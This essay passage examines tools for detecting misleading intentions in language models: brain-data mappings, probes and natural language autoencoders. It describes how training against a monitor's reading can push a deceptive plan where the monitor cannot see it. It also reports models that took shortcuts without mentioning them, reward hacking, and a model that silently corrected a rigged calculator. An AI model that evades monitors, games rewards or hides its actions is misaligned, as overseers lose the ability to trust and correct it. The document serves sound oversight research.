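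The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes activation patching as the gold standard for finding causes. Researchers run a model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, then copy individual activations from the normal run into the corrupted one. If copying one activation restores the original output, that activation carries information the output depends on. Researchers cannot run a comparable experiment on people in a scanner, so the causal evidence has to come from the model, even if the label comes from brain data.

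### Training a model against its reading

Hyperalignment also benefits from the fact that participants' brains haven't been trained to produce a particular scan, although participants can move or stop paying attention. A developer can train an AI model to produce a particular reading by making that reading part of the model's training score.

Suppose that a model's tendency to mislead depends on the sum of two units, and that the map reads only the first. A misleading email earns 10 points because it gets a better price, an honest one earns 7, and the developer subtracts one point for each unit of the reading:

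| What the model does | First unit | Second unit | Reading | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads, with the plan in the first unit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Writes an honest email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Misleads, with the plan in the second unit | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The developer hopes that training will lead to the second row, but the third scores higher. In the third row, the plan has moved into the residual, where the map can't detect it. Training won't necessarily lead there, and honesty may be easier to learn. But the map's reading is the same in both rows, so the developer can't use it to tell which happened.

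In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but it also took more of them without mentioning them. Although that penalty applied to text, Naseem's survey reports a similar weakness in lie detectors that read activations, which work reasonably well but have difficulty when a model has learned to evade them. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that if developers reward models for harmless-looking translations of their activations into text, the models may learn to satisfy the reader.

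Using brain data doesn't remove this problem. The human recordings stay fixed, but the model's map into the common space depends on its activations, which training can change. Refitting the map might reveal the plan in its new location, if the original stimuli still evoke it. If the developer then penalised the new reading, the plan could move again.

The safest policy is to keep the reading out of the training score and use it only for testing. Even then, a developer who discards every version of a model with a bad reading selects for good readings, though much more weakly than direct training would. A second, independent reading that plays no part in these decisions would help show whether the first still works.

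### Probes and translations into text

The company could also look for misleading intentions without scanning anyone. The simplest tool is a probe trained on human labels. Researchers collect examples in which a model misleads someone and examples in which it doesn't, then calculate the difference between the average activations of the two groups. They score a new activation vector by taking its inner product with this difference, which takes very little computing.

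*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a success with probes. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three sets of tasks. Its researchers calculated a direction from simple artificial code examples, then used probes to detect the behaviour. The probes caught cases that another AI system missed when reading the models' written reasoning, and also worked on tasks quite different from their training data.

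The researchers checked the direction's meaning by finding the texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This is good evidence that the direction represents cheating in general and not a quirk of computer code. It also shows that reading about cheating can activate the direction, so a monitor has to distinguish a model that is cheating from one that is summarising an article about cheating. A monitor that used brain-based labels would have the same difficulty. Probes also detect only what researchers have thought to label, and Naseem cautions that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

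Other tools can find concepts that nobody has labelled. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, a linear map for each layer that reads out the concepts represented there. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than an earlier version did.

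Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation vector h into a text description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards both copies for reducing the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The text serves as the common space, and the error is the residual. The trained versions recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so the descriptions miss 20–40% of it.

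This score does not require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers now start by training both copies on ordinary summaries written by another AI model, which mostly prevents this. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

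Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to neural activity, but the method needs no brain recordings and describes activations in words. These descriptions are easy to use, but readers may trust them too much. They contain many false claims about what the model has just read. For instance, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check than claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the text.

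One case shows that applying a label like "intends to mislead" requires care. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only when it gave the answer, not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A monitor that recorded only whether "deception" appeared would have missed this distinction.

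The three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What people provide | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map to brain recordings | Many hours of scans with paired stimuli | Labels needn't depend on how people describe their own states | No evidence yet for intentions |
| Probe | Labelled examples | Cheap enough to run constantly | Finds only what researchers have labelled |
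| Translation into text | Text and example summaries | Can reveal things nobody thought to look for | False claims and high cost |

The company's model may produce millions of tokens a day, so the compute needed to monitor it matters. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It would be sensible to run probes on all activations and use the autoencoder to describe only those that the probes flag.

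In December 2026, Lindsey said that translating a model's activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey said the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A brain-based map has passed far fewer tests than these tools, so for now Anthropic would have no good reason to rely on it instead.

### What brain data could add

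*Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* makes the best argument for brain data, which is that researchers can test their definition of a mental operation in people before they look for it in a model. For example, researchers might define lying as saying something that conflicts with a belief one still holds. They could check in brain recordings whether this definition separates lies from mistakes, then look for the same pattern in a model. Human labels might miss this distinction if the labelers saw only the words.

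Critics reply that overseers need to prevent harmful behaviour, whether or not it resembles human lying. A model might give false answers because the conversation has led it to play a dishonest character, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a belief or an intention. A definition based on human brains could miss this case, even though the answers would mislead people just as much. The critics also point out that a method that works for both brains and models is harder to develop than one that works only for models. Supporters answer that people have to translate what they care about into a model's terms at some point anyway. For the company's emails, the critics seem right that the first priority is to detect false impressions, whatever causes them. Distinguishing a lie from a mistake becomes more useful afterwards, when the company has to decide how to fix the model.

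Researchers can also map brain data into a language model's internal space. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) describes CorText, a system that does this with fMRI responses to natural scenes. From brain data alone, CorText could describe what a person had seen and answer questions about it, even for categories of scene that were absent from its training. If similar systems worked for more than visual scenes, overseers could translate both a person's brain activity and a model's activations into text and compare the descriptions instead of the vectors. But both translations would depend on language models, which might introduce similarities of their own.

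A more ambitious idea, which Toneva calls brain-tuning, is to train models on brain recordings so that they become easier to compare with people. Researchers record people's brain activity as they listen to an audiobook or watch a film, then adjust a language model's internal representations to match the recordings more closely. Toneva reports that language models tuned on responses to speech predict brain activity better even for new people and new stories, and that the improvement involves more than word length. Their successive layers also follow the brain's stages of processing more closely. The main obstacle is that tuning a large model takes more recordings than a single study usually provides.

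Toneva aims to learn about brains, and better agreement with the auditory cortex wouldn't make a model's intentions easier to read. Brain-tuning also trains the model to match a brain, so a high match score afterwards is weaker evidence that the two are alike. An overseer would have to test the tuned model on people, stimuli and measures that weren't used in the tuning.

One project has tried to use brain data to improve language models' moral reasoning. The researchers used fMRI recordings of people reading short accounts of harmful, impure or neutral acts and rating how moral they were. They reduced each recording to 1,024 values and trained four BERT-type models to predict those values. They also gave the models ordinary training on a test of everyday moral judgments. Adding the brain data did not consistently improve the models' answers. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the main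 set of questions and 1 point on a harder set, but both gains were within the margin of error.

The project's members called their attempt inconclusive. After training on the recordings, the models didn't predict brain activity any better than before. They had apparently learned little from the brain data, so the experiment couldn't show whether learning more from it would have helped. The recordings were also few and noisy, and the models were small by current standards.

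A better experiment would test whether brain recordings add anything to human labels, which are much cheaper to collect. Researchers could train one probe on labels alone and another on the same labels plus brain recordings, then test both on models with known hidden aims. They should also train a third probe with the recordings shuffled between stimuli, because even uninformative data can change a classifier. If the probe with unshuffled recordings detected more cases than the other two at the same rate of false alarms, the recordings would have added something that the labels lacked. It would also be worth training a fourth probe on labels alone, with the money for the scans spent on more labelled examples.
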